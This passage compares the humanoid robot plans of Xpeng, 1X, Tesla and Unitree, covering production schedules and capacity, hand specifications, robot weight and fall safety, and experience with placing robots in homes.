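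By starting with households, 1X has the advantage of learning about homes from the beginning, including which chores people ask for and how they react to an operator. Xpeng will get better information about how long its robots last by starting in shops, since a robot working ten hours a day reaches 720 hours in 72 days.

### Where Xpeng is ahead and behind

Xpeng has kept closer to its schedule than its rivals, delaying mass production by at most a month, but production has not yet started. It has also moved up its date for homes since March 2025, while Tesla no longer gives one. Xpeng's earlier date could reflect real progress or the kind of optimism that Tesla later had to correct.

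Xpeng plans to sell to outside businesses in the second half of 2027, which puts it level with Tesla or up to six months ahead. It is well behind Unitree, which already sells thousands of humanoids. It is also slightly behind Tesla and 1X in production, which both have already started. Xpeng's line could make up to 48,000 robots a year on one shift, compared with an initial 10,000 for 1X, so it could overtake 1X quickly. But 1X wants to reach 100,000 a year by the end of 2027, so Xpeng might not keep that lead.

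Iron and Neo have similar hand specifications, with 21 degrees of freedom per hand for Iron and 22 for Neo. Iron weighs 62 kg and Neo 30 kg, so Iron would release about twice as much energy in a fall from the same height. For a family with small children, that may matter more than the difference in price.

Xpeng is furthest behind in experience with robots in homes. 1X began placing robots in its employees' homes before supplying any customers, while Xpeng's announced plans for early 2027 cover only its shops. Xpeng could start to catch up cheaply by placing a few dozen of the first Irons in its own employees' homes.
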